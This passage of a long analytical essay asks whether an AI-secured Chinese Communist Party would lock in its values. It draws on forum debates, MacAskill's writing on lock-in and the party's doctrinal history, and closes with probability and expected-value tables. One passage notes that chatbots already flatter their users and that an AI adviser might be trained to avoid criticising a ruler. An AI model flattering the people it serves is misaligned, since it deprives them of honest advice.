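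The leader could also write a text that bound only his successors. The machines would obey him while he lived and follow the text after his death, so he would give up nothing. A general secretary would probably like this arrangement best, especially one who thinks, as Xi does, that the Soviet Union made a fatal mistake in choosing Gorbachev. The text would very likely protect the party's monopoly. Whether it also fixed the governing goal would depend on how far he trusted later leaders to choose one.

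But he could keep rewriting the text until he died, so his successors would be stuck with whatever he believed at the end of his life. In Mao's case, that would have meant the Cultural Revolution.

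## Could a party made secure by AI still change by choice?

A general secretary whose AI systems obeyed him could change the party's goal at any time, and nobody could stop him. Party leaders have mostly changed course under pressure, such as hunger at home or hostile troops on the border. If AI took that pressure away, any change would have to come from what the leaders themselves wanted or learned.

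A party made secure by AI would probably keep revising its doctrine, because leaders find that useful, and it might well change its governing goal too. But most of the reasons for expecting it to change suggest kinder or cleverer rule, and few suggest that it would let anyone else compete for power.

### Would a secure party relax?

In the forum post that titotal criticised, OscarD argued that a government needs to rule harshly only if it fears losing power. With superintelligent AI, everybody might know that overthrowing the party was impossible. Tiny drones could disable anyone who attempted serious violence, so the police would have less reason to stop dangerous ideas from spreading. The party might then forbid little besides violent rebellion, which would be a vast improvement on today's censorship.

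OscarD raised two objections to this himself. Entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control, and free speech is worth less if it can't change anything. He ended up expecting only somewhat more personal freedom than people in China have now.

The party's history gives the argument some support. The Anti-Rightist Campaign followed criticism of the party in 1957, and a long period of tighter control followed the protests of 1989. In the collection edited by Chiu and colleagues, Alice Miller describes a cycle of "relaxation" and "re-tightening" throughout the reform era, and she takes Xi's push to extend the party's reach into society as a sign of how worried the party is about its hold on power. If that fear causes repression, a party that no longer had it should repress less.

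But Mao was more secure than any leader since, and far more brutal. He still saw enemies everywhere, so a leader can evidently be safe without feeling safe. Jude Blanchette, another contributor to the collection, traces the party's "siege mentality" to a series of crises that nearly destroyed it, beginning in 1927, when its Nationalist allies turned on it. Leaders who grew up on that history might keep looking for threats long after AI had removed the real ones.

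Better technology has also made it easier to repress people before they have done anything. From 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims, most of whom had done nothing violent. A police computer system there flagged people for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity. But officials in Xinjiang were afraid of separatism and terrorist attacks, whereas OscarD was imagining a party with nothing to fear, so this doesn't refute him. No party has ever been in that position, so there is no direct historical test of his argument.

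If the party did relax, it would at first change only its methods. Its goals might change later if its leaders listened to what people said. Citizens who can argue about politics without going to prison may eventually persuade a ruler they can't remove, which partly answers OscarD's second objection.

### What abundance might change

Another commenter under the post, enterthewoods, suggested that dictators often oppress people because their position forces them to, and that a ruler with almost unlimited wealth could make everyone's life very good by giving away a small fraction of it. As evidence, the commenter cited the "dictator game", an experiment in which one player receives money and decides how much to share with a stranger who has no say. Players give away about a quarter on average, though roughly a third give nothing. enterthewoods admitted that this might be a naively optimistic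 view of human morality, and called it "more of a hope than a solution".

The experiments are a poor guide to how the Politburo would behave. Most of the players are students dividing small sums, and they give much less when the rules also let them take money from the other player. People who reach the top of the party have spent decades competing for power, so they probably care about it more than the average student.

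Power is also harder to share than money. A ruler who gave away a hundredth of an enormous economy would hardly notice, but one who let a rival party stand in a fair election could lose power altogether. So abundance makes it easier for a ruler to share wealth, but his monopoly on power stays as valuable to him as before.

But abundance would make the party's doctrine harder to defend. Since 2017 the party has defined the principal contradiction in Chinese society partly as "inadequate development", which would make no sense if machines could supply whatever people needed. Since 1987 it has also justified allowing private employers by saying that China is too poor to skip the primary stage of socialism. Marx expected a communist society to distribute goods according to need once they were abundant, and the party still names communism as its ultimate aim. A party with AGI would therefore have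 to begin the transition to communism or find a new reason to delay it.

OscarD thought the party would probably still share the benefits of AI with people whose work it no longer needed, but he feared that a state might stop looking after such people if they had no political power. However rich China became, its leaders could also still hold to one part of their governing goal, which is to make China stronger than the United States.

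### Would better advice make better rulers?

In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt stressed the ways powerful people prefer to work out what to do. He also asked, more specifically, whether leaders would use technology that could make them more intelligent, and whether they would use technology that could make them wiser.

OscarD replied that getting superhuman advice matters more than whether people enhance themselves, but he allowed that wisdom might be different and that the ruler might have to be wise himself. That seems right, because a ruler can take good advice on building chip factories without understanding much about chips, but advice that he is wrong about what China should be for will have no effect unless he is willing to take it seriously.

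An AI adviser would have a great advantage over human advisers because it would have no career to protect. Peng Dehuai lost his post for criticising the Great Leap, but an AI could have kept repeating his criticism to Mao. However, the engineers who trained it would have careers to protect, and knowing what had happened to Peng, they might train it to avoid such criticism. Today's chatbots already tend to flatter their users, even when nobody is afraid of the user.

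Some evidence suggests that China's leaders listen to experts about AI. Joseph_Chu reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, said he had met a Politburo member who took the danger of an AI takeover very seriously. In late November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on the internet where, according to *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems* (Grey, 2025), members discussed how AI could monitor public opinion, flag undesirable trends and help the state intervene before dissent escalated. Both accounts are secondhand, and they show leaders learning how to stay in control, which any ruler would want to know. A better sign for Cotton-Barratt's question would be a leader who funded research that might show his own aims to be mistaken.

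### Two lessons from the Soviet collapse

The party has its own reason to avoid rigid ideas. After the Soviet Union fell in 1991, party researchers spent years studying why. According to the American political scientist David Shambaugh's *China's Communist Party: Atrophy and Adaptation* (2008), their first explanations mostly blamed Gorbachev and Western subversion. Later ones looked further back, to a dogmatic ideology, a stagnant economy, a privileged elite and an inactive party organisation. The researchers concluded that a ruling party has to keep adapting. In a 2004 decision on how to govern better, the Central Committee warned members that the party had not been born to power and could not assume it would hold power forever.

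Xi has drawn a different lesson from the Soviet collapse, which in 2013 he blamed largely on "historical nihilism", one of the trends that Document No. 9 condemned. The Diplomat's *The CCP's Changing Understanding of the Soviet Union's Collapse* (2022) quotes him as saying that the rejection of Lenin and Stalin "messed up the thinking", until the Soviet party could not even control its army.

Officials and scholars have since repeated the point. Ji, then deputy director of the party's Central Translation Office, argued in *Lessons from the Collapse of Soviet Communism* (2017) that the Soviet elite demoralised the country by repudiating its own heritage. Hu argues in *The Symptoms, Damages, and Lessons of Historical Nihilism* that the Soviet party lost public trust by opening Lenin's and Stalin's legacy to criticism, and that new technology makes such criticism harder to contain. In early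 2022 ordinary party officials watched a 94-minute documentary on the subject, which ChinaTalk's *Learning from the Soviet Collapse* describes as intentionally unnerving.

CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union's Collapse* concludes that the lessons China has drawn from the collapse have changed significantly over time. The older lesson encourages leaders to revise doctrine, and the newer one discourages them from admitting it. Leaders can follow both by revising doctrine without saying so, and the 1981 resolution on Mao did something similar. But the resolution also criticised Mao harshly, and an official who wrote about a past leader that way today could be accused of historical nihilism.

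Both lessons are about avoiding collapse, so neither would apply if AI really made the party secure. Leaders who couldn't lose power would not need to update their doctrine to survive. They would also have less reason to hide embarrassing history, so they might become both more honest about the past and less interested in adapting.

### What will officials remember?

For now the party is not secure, and the newer lesson affects what its officials know. Daniel Koss argues in the collection edited by Chiu and colleagues that the party used to compromise by letting fairly accurate accounts of its past circulate among officials while giving the public a censored version. He thinks that since 2017 inspectors have been ending this arrangement by disciplining the historians.

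His main example is Hebei province. Its party historians had access to classified material, and a separate government office compiled long, detailed records of local life. Neither answered to the propaganda department. After the inspections, the party's history office had a list of 41 tasks. Its staff now meet every month to study Xi's latest statements and must write a history of poverty relief that presents his campaign as the completion of a century's work.

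Koss also compares the party's verdicts on its own past. In 1981 it blamed the disasters under Mao partly on "over-concentrating power in one individual", and criticised other leaders too, including Deng. Its 2021 resolution mostly leaves out the lesson about concentrated power, which would have been inconvenient while Xi was gathering support for a third term. Koss calls this a case of the dictator's dilemma, in which a ruler who controls what people may say also loses information he needs.

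He shows convincingly that officials are getting worse history, but he doesn't identify a decision that the leaders got wrong because of it. Xi himself knows the Cultural Revolution from experience, since Red Guards denounced him as a teenager and his father spent years in detention. The loss matters more for officials who are too young to remember that period. If AI kept the present generation of leaders alive, the party would at least retain people who do remember it. AI might also preserve complete archives that a later leader could search in an afternoon, but that leader would first have to suspect that the official version was missing something.

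### Are local officials still experimenting?

The party learned much of what it knew about markets from local experiments, so a decline in such experiments would be another sign that it was losing the ability to learn. Researchers disagree about whether they have declined.

Sebastian Heilmann, a German specialist on Chinese policymaking, estimates that provinces were running about 500 pilot projects in 2010 and only about 70 in 2016, according to The Economist's *China is conducting fewer local policy experiments under Xi Jinping*. The magazine blames Xi's dislike of independent subordinates and his campaign against corruption, which has made officials afraid that anyone who loses from an experiment will accuse them of graft. But Xi took over only at the end of 2012, so some of the fall may have come before him.

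*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses 3.7 million government documents to trace the origins of 115,679 policies from 2004 to 2020. Over the whole period, 82 per cent of the policies that prefectures (the level below provinces) carried out had started locally. But the share that the central government had started or taken up was around 30 per cent until 2012, then rose to 42 per cent between 2013 and 2020. A typical central policy used to reach about ten prefectures within three years and later reached nearly three times as many. Local governments also began to copy the wording of central documents much more closely.

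Luo and colleagues think officials responded to what got them promoted. Before 2013, officials who scored one standard deviation higher on an index of policy innovation were about 8 per cent more likely to be promoted. After 2013 that advantage disappeared, and a similar one appeared for officials who carried out central policies quickly. They found no link between innovation and corruption investigations, which counts somewhat against The Economist's explanation, though officials may still have been afraid even if investigators weren't singling out innovators.

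Heffer and Schubert (2023), in *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They read the opening passages of more than 3,000 regulations that ten cities issued between 2010 and 2019, and counted those that authorised, called for or built on trials, pilots, demonstrations or new models. Experimentation dipped in every city at some point between 2012 and 2014 but had picked up again by 2016. Over the whole decade it declined in only one city, and only slightly. They argue that Xi has made experimenting compulsory. In 2015 officials began to face punishment for "inaction", and in 2019 the Central Committee ruled that an official without enough entrepreneurial spirit should not get a good evaluation.

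These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different things. If Beijing orders a city to run a pilot, Heffer and Schubert would count it as an experiment and Luo and colleagues as a top-down policy, and both would be right. ChinaFile's *What Does Xi Jinping's Top-Down Leadership Mean for Innovation in China?* describes the same pattern, in which local governments still run pilots but need approval from above first. *Institutionalized trial and error* describes how the central government selects local experiments and turns them into national policy.

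But prior approval matters a great deal for the party's values. In the 1980s farmers and traders did things that doctrine forbade, and the party found a socialist name for them afterwards. As late as 2013 the city of Foshan advertised for foreigners to work in its investment office and asked for permission three months later. If officials must ask first, practice can't change before doctrine in the same way. Beijing could already stop experiments it disliked, as it did with local elections in Sichuan that residents liked, but it usually had to find out about them first.

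The party seems willing to accept economic losses for this control. In a 2026 summary of their work, Luo and colleagues estimate that the costs of centralising industrial policy have exceeded the benefits by more than four to one, mainly because the industries Beijing chooses suit local conditions less well. The estimate is rough and covers one kind of policy, and the leaders may not believe it.

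AI could make tight control less damaging to the economy, and so remove a reason to loosen it again. OscarD thought that a superintelligent planner might compete with markets and would probably avoid blunders on the scale of the Great Leap. Wei Dai, another commenter, expected that many separate agents would still process information in such an economy, but that each would be a copy of the central AI or share its values. Agents in Anhui might then discover a better way to farm, as the villagers of Xiaogang did, but they would not do it in secret or have goals that differed from Beijing's.

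### Rules that write party values into AI

China already requires chatbot providers to uphold the official "core socialist values" under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. The measures also ban output that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system.

The party adopted its twelve core socialist values in 2012. They include patriotism and harmony, but also democracy, freedom and equality. An AI that interpreted those words literally could cause the party a lot of trouble, so in practice their meaning depends on officials and technical standards. A standard of February 2024 recommended that developers keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it every week. It also called for at least 2,000 test questions, and a model had to give acceptable answers to at least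 90 per cent of a sample of them.

A rule with a weekly update leaves room for change. The measures also expect providers to correct a model that produces illegal content, including by retraining it. An earlier draft gave them three months to do so, but the final version dropped the deadline. In effect, providers must follow whatever the people in charge currently want, rather than a fixed text.

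The same is true of models trained on Xi's ideas. In May 2024 a research institute under the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, announced a language model whose training material included Xi Jinping Thought. Xi's successor could have it retrained on his own speeches in a few weeks. The party's human members change much more slowly. Many who were members in the late 1970s had joined during the Cultural Revolution, and the party spent years removing officials who had risen through it.

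Party officials want to extend this kind of control to algorithms in general. Zhao Weidong, a deputy head of Beijing's propaganda department, wrote in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, that the authorities should "strengthen value guidance over algorithms" so that technology helps spread core socialist values. Grey describes this as hard-wiring the party's values into AI, but the words Grey quotes suggest a looser arrangement in which officials keep steering the algorithms. They are also one city official's proposal and have no legal force.

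So the present rules let the centre replace a doctrine faster than it ever could with human believers. But they could also make change less likely by leaving fewer alternatives to choose from. In May 1978 a national newspaper published an article arguing that practice is the only test of truth. Hu Fuming, a philosophy teacher in Nanjing, wrote the first draft, which contradicted the official line that whatever Mao had decided must stand. Reformers around Hu Yaobang revised and published it, and it helped Deng's side win the argument that year. A writing assistant that followed today's rules would probably have advised Hu Fuming against writing it.

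The leaders need not live under the same restrictions. The 2023 measures apply to services for the public and exempt models that an organisation develops for its own use, so a general secretary could lawfully consult a model that was trained on uncensored material and would discuss any subject. If he wanted to know whether the party was mistaken, he would have a better chance of finding out than any earlier ruler. But hardly anyone else in China could check the answer, or raise the question if he didn't.

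## How should the party's record change estimates of the danger?

The danger of a party-led future depends on how likely the party's values are to become permanent and how much would be lost if they did. titotal objects that the party has changed too often for anyone to treat its values as fixed, and this objection could lower either estimate. We can count how often the party has already changed, though nobody can calculate whether a future general secretary would ask an AI if the party was mistaken.

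### If the past rate continued

The simplest assumption is that a change is equally likely every year. If the yearly rate is r, the chance of no change in t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies this kind of model to AI agents that carry out long tasks. If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25 per cent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggests treating the constant rate as a baseline and looking for departures from it.

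The party replaced its principal contradiction four times in the 77 years between 1949 and 2026: in 1956, in 1957, between 1978 and 1981, and in 2017. That is about once every 19 years. At this rate, we should expect about five more replacements in the next century, and the chance of none is 0.6 per cent. The rate would have to be about 50 times lower for the chance of none to be 90 per cent.

The result is very different for the party's governing goal, and it depends on what counts as a change.

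| What counts as a change | Number since 1949 | Rate per year | Chance of none in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new principal contradiction | 4 | 0.052 | 0.6% |
| A new governing goal, counting only 1978 | 1 | 0.013 | 27% |
| A new governing goal, also counting Mao's return to class struggle | 2 | 0.026 | 7% |
| Loss of the party monopoly | 0 | 0 to 0.039 | 2% to 100% |

The last row gives a range because the party has never lost its monopoly, and that record is consistent with many different yearly chances of losing it. Even if the chance had been 0.039 every year, the party would have had a one-in-20 chance of keeping its monopoly for 77 years, so we can't rule that rate out by the usual 95 per cent standard. At that rate, the party would have only a 2 per cent chance of keeping it for another century.

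A single event is hardly more informative than none. By a similar standard, one change of goal in 77 years is compatible with a 97 per cent chance of no change in the next century, and also with a chance below 0.1 per cent. Four changes of formula are somewhat more informative. Even at the lowest rate compatible with them, about 0.014 a year, the party would have only a 24 per cent chance of keeping its present formula for a hundred years. So if nothing important about the world changed, titotal would almost certainly be right about doctrine, but we could say very little about the goal or the monopoly.

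### Why the rates may not carry over

The model treats changes as independent, but the party's were not, so its record contains fewer separate pieces of evidence than the table suggests. Mao's revision of 1957 reversed the one the party had made a year earlier, so one quarrel produced half the revisions. Counting from 1958 leaves two revisions in 68 years, which raises the chance of none in a century from 0.6 to about 5 per cent. The revision completed in 1981 was also the official explanation for the new goal of 1978, so the doctrine and the goal changed for the same reasons.

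The chance of change might also fall as an institution gets older. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, uses Lindy's law. Under this rule, the longer something that doesn't perish naturally has lasted, the longer we should expect it to go on lasting. If its expected remaining life equals its present age, it has a one in four chance of reaching twice that age, a one in nine chance of reaching three times that age, and so on.

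Lindy's law gives the party's monopoly a 19 per cent chance of lasting another century and a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years. A constant rate of collapse with the same expected remaining life, 77 years, gives 27 per cent for the century but only about two in a million for the thousand years. The two assumptions give similar estimates over the period people usually plan for, but very different ones over the period that matters to people worried about lock-in. It isn't obvious that ruling parties follow Lindy's law, since the Soviet party fell after 74 years in power.

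Neither assumption makes permanent rule likely, however. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in as lasting for millions of years. For the party's doctrine to have a 90 per cent chance of staying the same for even one million years, the rate of revision would have to fall from its past level by a factor of about 500,000. Slightly better surveillance or a longer-lived leader would not reduce it nearly that much. Anyone who expects lock-in has to believe that AI would remove nearly all the causes of change, and we can't judge that from the party's record because no party has ever had such AI.

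The risk of losing power could also fall in stages, as Finnveden and his co-authors suggested. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and imagines the leaders of a world government who secure their position for ten years, then another twenty, then another forty. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of failing in each period. After ten periods, or about 10,000 years, they would still have a 35 per cent chance of being in power. If the yearly risk had stayed at its initial level, they would have had practically no chance. A party that only ever managed to secure its position for the next period could therefore last far longer than its early record suggested.

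### The roulette wheel

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel to answer people who argue that values will keep changing because they have changed in the past. He also compares it to a ball that rolls over hilly ground, changing speed and direction, until it comes to rest in a valley. These comparisons weaken titotal's argument, because we would expect the party to have changed its aims before AGI existed whether or not lock-in was coming.

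But we know that a roulette ball will stop because we understand friction, and the analogy gives no reason to think that anything like friction acts on history. MacAskill's reason is that technology may be about to end the main causes of past change, such as the deaths of rulers and competition between countries. His conclusion rests entirely on that claim. The party's own record is at most weak evidence that change is slowing. The gaps between its last four formulas were about one, 24 and 36 years, but three gaps are far too few to show a trend, and the shortest was due to Mao.

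In a footnote in *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) accepts only for the sake of argument that nothing in the past had lasting effects. He thinks early inventions made every later generation richer, and he mentions the spread of broad values, such as liberal or authoritarian ones, as another possible lasting effect. If he is right, "constant flux" poorly describes even the period before AI.

Overall, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, from terrible futures to wonderful ones. A one-in-three chance of settling everything and a two-in-three chance of settling nothing would produce this figure, but so could many smaller changes, so it shouldn't be read as the probability of lock-in. He attributes more than half of the reduction to things other than human extinction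 or AI taking control from people, so who holds power could matter a great deal. But he offers the figure as a personal view, without a calculation, and it is about the whole world, not China.

Finnveden and his co-authors make a more general argument for expecting stability eventually. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, the chance that it has entered one grows over time. A chance of 1 per cent a year amounts to 63 per cent over a century and more than 99 per cent over five centuries. At 0.1 per cent a year, it takes a thousand years to reach 63 per cent. As long as the yearly chance doesn't shrink towards zero, the society will almost certainly enter such a state eventually.

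The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show what a society will settle on. A stable state could be a dictatorship or a democracy that keeps certain rights forever. The longer the party takes to settle, the more likely it is to change first. If its governing goal kept changing at a rate of 0.013 a year, and it had a 1 per cent chance each year of locking in whatever goal it then held, the chance that it locked in its present goal before changing it would be 43 per cent. With a 0.1 per cent chance of lock-in each year, this falls to 7 per cent.

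So titotal's objection is strongest if lock-in is far away. But many people who worry about lock-in expect powerful AI soon. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, starts within ten years. At past rates, the party has about a 40 per cent chance of adopting a new principal contradiction in any given decade, but only about a 12 per cent chance of adopting a new governing goal. If lock-in came that soon, the party would probably still have roughly the goal it has now.

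A reader of that summary asked what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI institutions with different values went on competing. Natural selection might then continue, and the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. This is a good objection to the title but a weaker one to the full essay. There, MacAskill argues that defence might become so much easier than attack that rivals could no longer conquer each other. He also thinks two countries could sign a treaty that AI systems on both sides would enforce indefinitely. If he is wrong about both, China's rivals would keep pressing the party to change, and the old rates would be a better guide.

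### Change is not improvement

Even if we knew that the party's values would keep changing, we wouldn't know whether they would improve, and fixed values would at least rule out changes for the worse. The revision of 1957 helped justify the persecution of half a million people, while the revision that ended in 1981 accompanied an enormous rise in living standards.

It also matters who can propose a change and what they may propose. A party could replace its governing goal every twenty years without ever considering one that required it to share power. That would be change within limits. If change were free, people could question the limits too, and the leaders might lose the argument.

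MacAskill thinks free change is much less likely under a dictator, although a dictator could reflect for a long time or give up power. In his view, moral progress often depends on open debate, where people face social pressure to justify their views, and a dictator "needn't ever encounter opposing points of view". He also suggests that moral progress may need new generations who grow up without too much interference in their beliefs, just as new scientific theories are sometimes accepted only after older scientists have died. If a party could design its citizens' preferences, it might lose this source of progress even while it kept revising its economic policy.

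OscarD made a similar case in the forum post that started the discussion. He didn't think that persecution of minorities, though terrible, would dominate the long-run value of a party-led future, because he imagined trillions of future people, most of them probably culturally Han Chinese. He worried most about the loss of moral progress. Over recent centuries, people have come to give more weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. He thought any moral truths still to be discovered would probably look strange to everyone alive now, and that a society that tolerates many points of view is more likely to find them. The next discovery might concern animals or digital minds, which could eventually far outnumber humans.

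OscarD's evidence for this was fairly weak. His impression was that most of the progress began in the West and that moral philosophy is stronger there. When a commenter asked about Eastern traditions and requested a citation, he admitted that the claim was "vibes-based". Joseph_Chu pointed out that Mohism, an ancient Chinese school of thought, is more than two thousand years older than utilitarianism and resembles it in judging actions by their consequences and stressing human equality.

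OscarD's best evidence was Taiwan, which shares much of China's cultural heritage but has democratic institutions and, he thought, does far better on pluralism and moral innovation. He concluded that the problem is the system the party has imposed, not Chinese values. If he is right, his case depends on the party's monopoly on power, the one layer that has not changed since 1949. The many changes in doctrine that titotal had in mind hardly affect his case.

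Taiwan also gives some reason for hope that OscarD didn't mention. The Nationalist Party, which ruled the island under martial law for almost four decades, had adopted a Leninist structure in the 1920s with Soviet help. It let an opposition party form in 1986 and accepted defeat in the presidential election of 2000. A party of this type can therefore give up its monopoly on power without a war or a collapse. But the Nationalists depended heavily on American protection and faced a growing opposition movement at home, and AI could free the Communist Party from such pressure.

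### Would an American-led future be better?

How bad a party-led future would be also depends on the alternative. Most people in this debate compare it with a future led by the United States, which several of OscarD's readers doubted would be much better.

One commenter was "pretty torn" and thought they might slightly prefer the Chinese future, despite their family's history with the party. They said the West has more of the philosophies OscarD likes, but also more people who believe that certain acts or thoughts deserve eternal punishment. They also feared that groups in the West might use AI to set up independent colonies with vast computing power and their own rules. Another commenter expected outcomes to vary more under American leadership, making the very worst ones more likely.

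The evidence about eternal punishment may point the other way. A researcher replied that in a survey of several countries, between 16 and 19 per cent of Chinese participants consistently endorsed making people who deserve it suffer unbearable pain forever, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of Americans. These participants had passed several checks for careless answers, but online surveys are unreliable on such an abstract question. The survey also measured the views of ordinary people, who may have no influence over a future that a few leaders control.

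Another reader asked whether the United States would still be a liberal democracy after it developed AGI. OscarD took seriously the possibility that it would not, but thought a risk of losing democracy was better than starting without it. Joseph_Chu feared that the owners of American AI companies might end up with everything while everyone else lived on payments the owners could stop.

Users of the forum LessWrong had a similar argument under *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a question from someone who is neither American nor Chinese. Several commenters stressed that America has courts, a free press and voters who can restrain its leaders. One expected China to distribute the gains from AI more equally, and another replied that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has been reluctant to give households money even in a downturn.

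The second of these commenters suggested that if AI took most Americans' jobs, the United States might adopt a generous basic income while paying lip service to capitalism, just as China after Mao adopted markets while paying lip service to socialism. The commenter thought America would get a couple of chances to change direction radically before anything was locked in, and that China might not.

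The comparison is useful because it concerns how soon each country can change direction. The party has shown that it can make a great change, but it did so only after Mao died. American voters don't have to wait for a leader to die. They will choose a president at least twice in the next ten years, which gives them more chances to change course but doesn't guarantee that they will choose well. The commenter's prediction about basic income is also a guess about what voters would want.

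### Would it matter who ruled?

The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that it might hardly matter who rules. In a footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he imagines that AI makes several thousand years' worth of progress in a few years and still does what its owner wants. He cares a lot about the relative power of Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg today, but he isn't sure how much he would care afterwards. Like OscarD, he argues that a ruler nobody could overthrow would have no reason to put people in camps, as Xi did with the Uyghurs. There would also be so much wealth that people would have little reason to quarrel over dividing it. As long as the ruler wasn't a sadist, he could let people enjoy themselves. Alexander thinks all three men meet this "low bar", and that replacing one with another isn't worth any serious risk to human survival.

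MacAskill is more worried about sadism. He thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, so they might, for example, torture their enemies for fun. This doesn't show that any particular Chinese leader has these traits. But for a permanent regime to avoid the danger, every later ruler would also have to be free of sadism, unless the first one never died.

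They also seem to disagree about how good a future can be. Alexander describes a world in which everybody has whatever they want. MacAskill calls something close to this a "common-sense utopia", and thinks that, compared with the best futures we could achieve, it might be only slightly better than the present. In his view, a ruler who kept everyone comfortable but never learned what else was worth doing could lose nearly all the possible value. If comfort is most of what matters, Alexander is right that it makes little difference who provides it.

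MacAskill also questions whether people can consistently worry about AI taking over but not about which country wins. If AI replaced us, it would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who thinks being replaced would be bad in the long run must believe that AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. He sees no good reason to have an opinion about that but not about whether a Chinese-led or an American-led future would be better. Someone could reply that humans differ from each other much less than they differ from machines. MacAskill accepts that this might be true but thinks human futures could still vary dramatically in value.

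In a later post, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander writes that the more important AI turns out to be, the more important it is "that the free world get it first", and he describes a natural reluctance to let dictators have superintelligence. The two posts are more consistent than they first appear, because in the first he was mostly comparing the choice of ruler with the risk that everyone dies. But the later post makes it hard to cite him as someone who thinks the choice of ruler is unimportant.

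### A rough calculation

An expected-value calculation, which averages the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, can show which of these disagreements matters most. MacAskill uses a similar method to compare avoiding catastrophe with improving the futures in which we avoid it. All the numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose the best future we could realistically hope for is worth 100, and an American-led future is worth 25 on average. A party-led future could take three forms. In a frozen future, the party keeps its current governing goal and its monopoly on power forever, even if it rewrites its doctrine. In a bounded future, it sometimes changes its goal but never gives up the monopoly. In an open future, it could be persuaded to change anything, including the monopoly. Suppose the frozen future is worth 5, the bounded one 10 and the open one 30.

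| | Frozen (worth 5) | Bounded (worth 10) | Open (worth 30) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before considering the party's record | 60% | 30% | 10% | 9 |
| If the record makes a bounded future likelier | 20% | 70% | 10% | 11 |
| If the record makes an open future likelier | 20% | 30% | 50% | 19 |

If the party had a 10 per cent chance of leading the world, the expected loss compared with an American-led future would be 1.6 points in the first row (a tenth of the difference between 25 and 9), 1.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third.

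titotal's objection changes only the probabilities of the three party-led futures. It tells us nothing about whether China will win, how good each future would be or what America would do instead. And the party's record mostly supports the second row. The party has changed its main goal, which makes a frozen future less likely, but it has never let another organisation compete for national power. With these numbers, accepting the objection reduces the danger by about an eighth. To reduce it by more than half, as in the third row, we would need evidence that the party might one day give up its monopoly, and for that Taiwan is more relevant than anything the Communist Party has done.

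Suppose a party free to choose new goals would sometimes choose terrible ones, as Mao did, so that a bounded future was worth only 4. Accepting the objection would then raise the estimated probability of a bounded future but lower the expected value slightly, from 7.2 to 6.8.

The values we assign to each future matter more than the party's record. Someone who agreed with Alexander's footnote might value the three party-led futures at 80, 85 and 90 and the American one at 90. The party-led future would then be worth 82.5 before we consider the record, so it would be foolish to accept more than about an 8 per cent risk of extinction to avoid it. With the first set of numbers, an American-led future with a 40 per cent chance of human survival would be better than a party-led one in which survival was certain. That conclusion would alarm most people, and it is a good reason to distrust such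 precise-looking values.

The value of an American-led future is just as uncertain. If it were worth 12 instead of 25, the expected loss would be only 0.3 points before considering the party's record. An average of 25 could also come from even chances of a future worth 60 and one worth minus 10. In unpublished work, MacAskill gives suffering four to ten times as much weight as happiness. If the minus 10 consisted of suffering and we gave it four times the weight, the average would fall to 10, almost the same as the value of the party-led future.

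The expected loss also depends directly on the chance that China leads at all. When Alexander wrote his later post, he thought the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which he considered equivalent to a lead of one or two years. Halving the chance of a party-led future would halve the expected loss, a much larger effect than moving from the first row of the table to the second. But as a commenter on LessWrong pointed out, people almost never get to choose between American AGI and Chinese AGI. A more realistic choice is between China getting it six to twelve months after the United States and getting it three to six months after.
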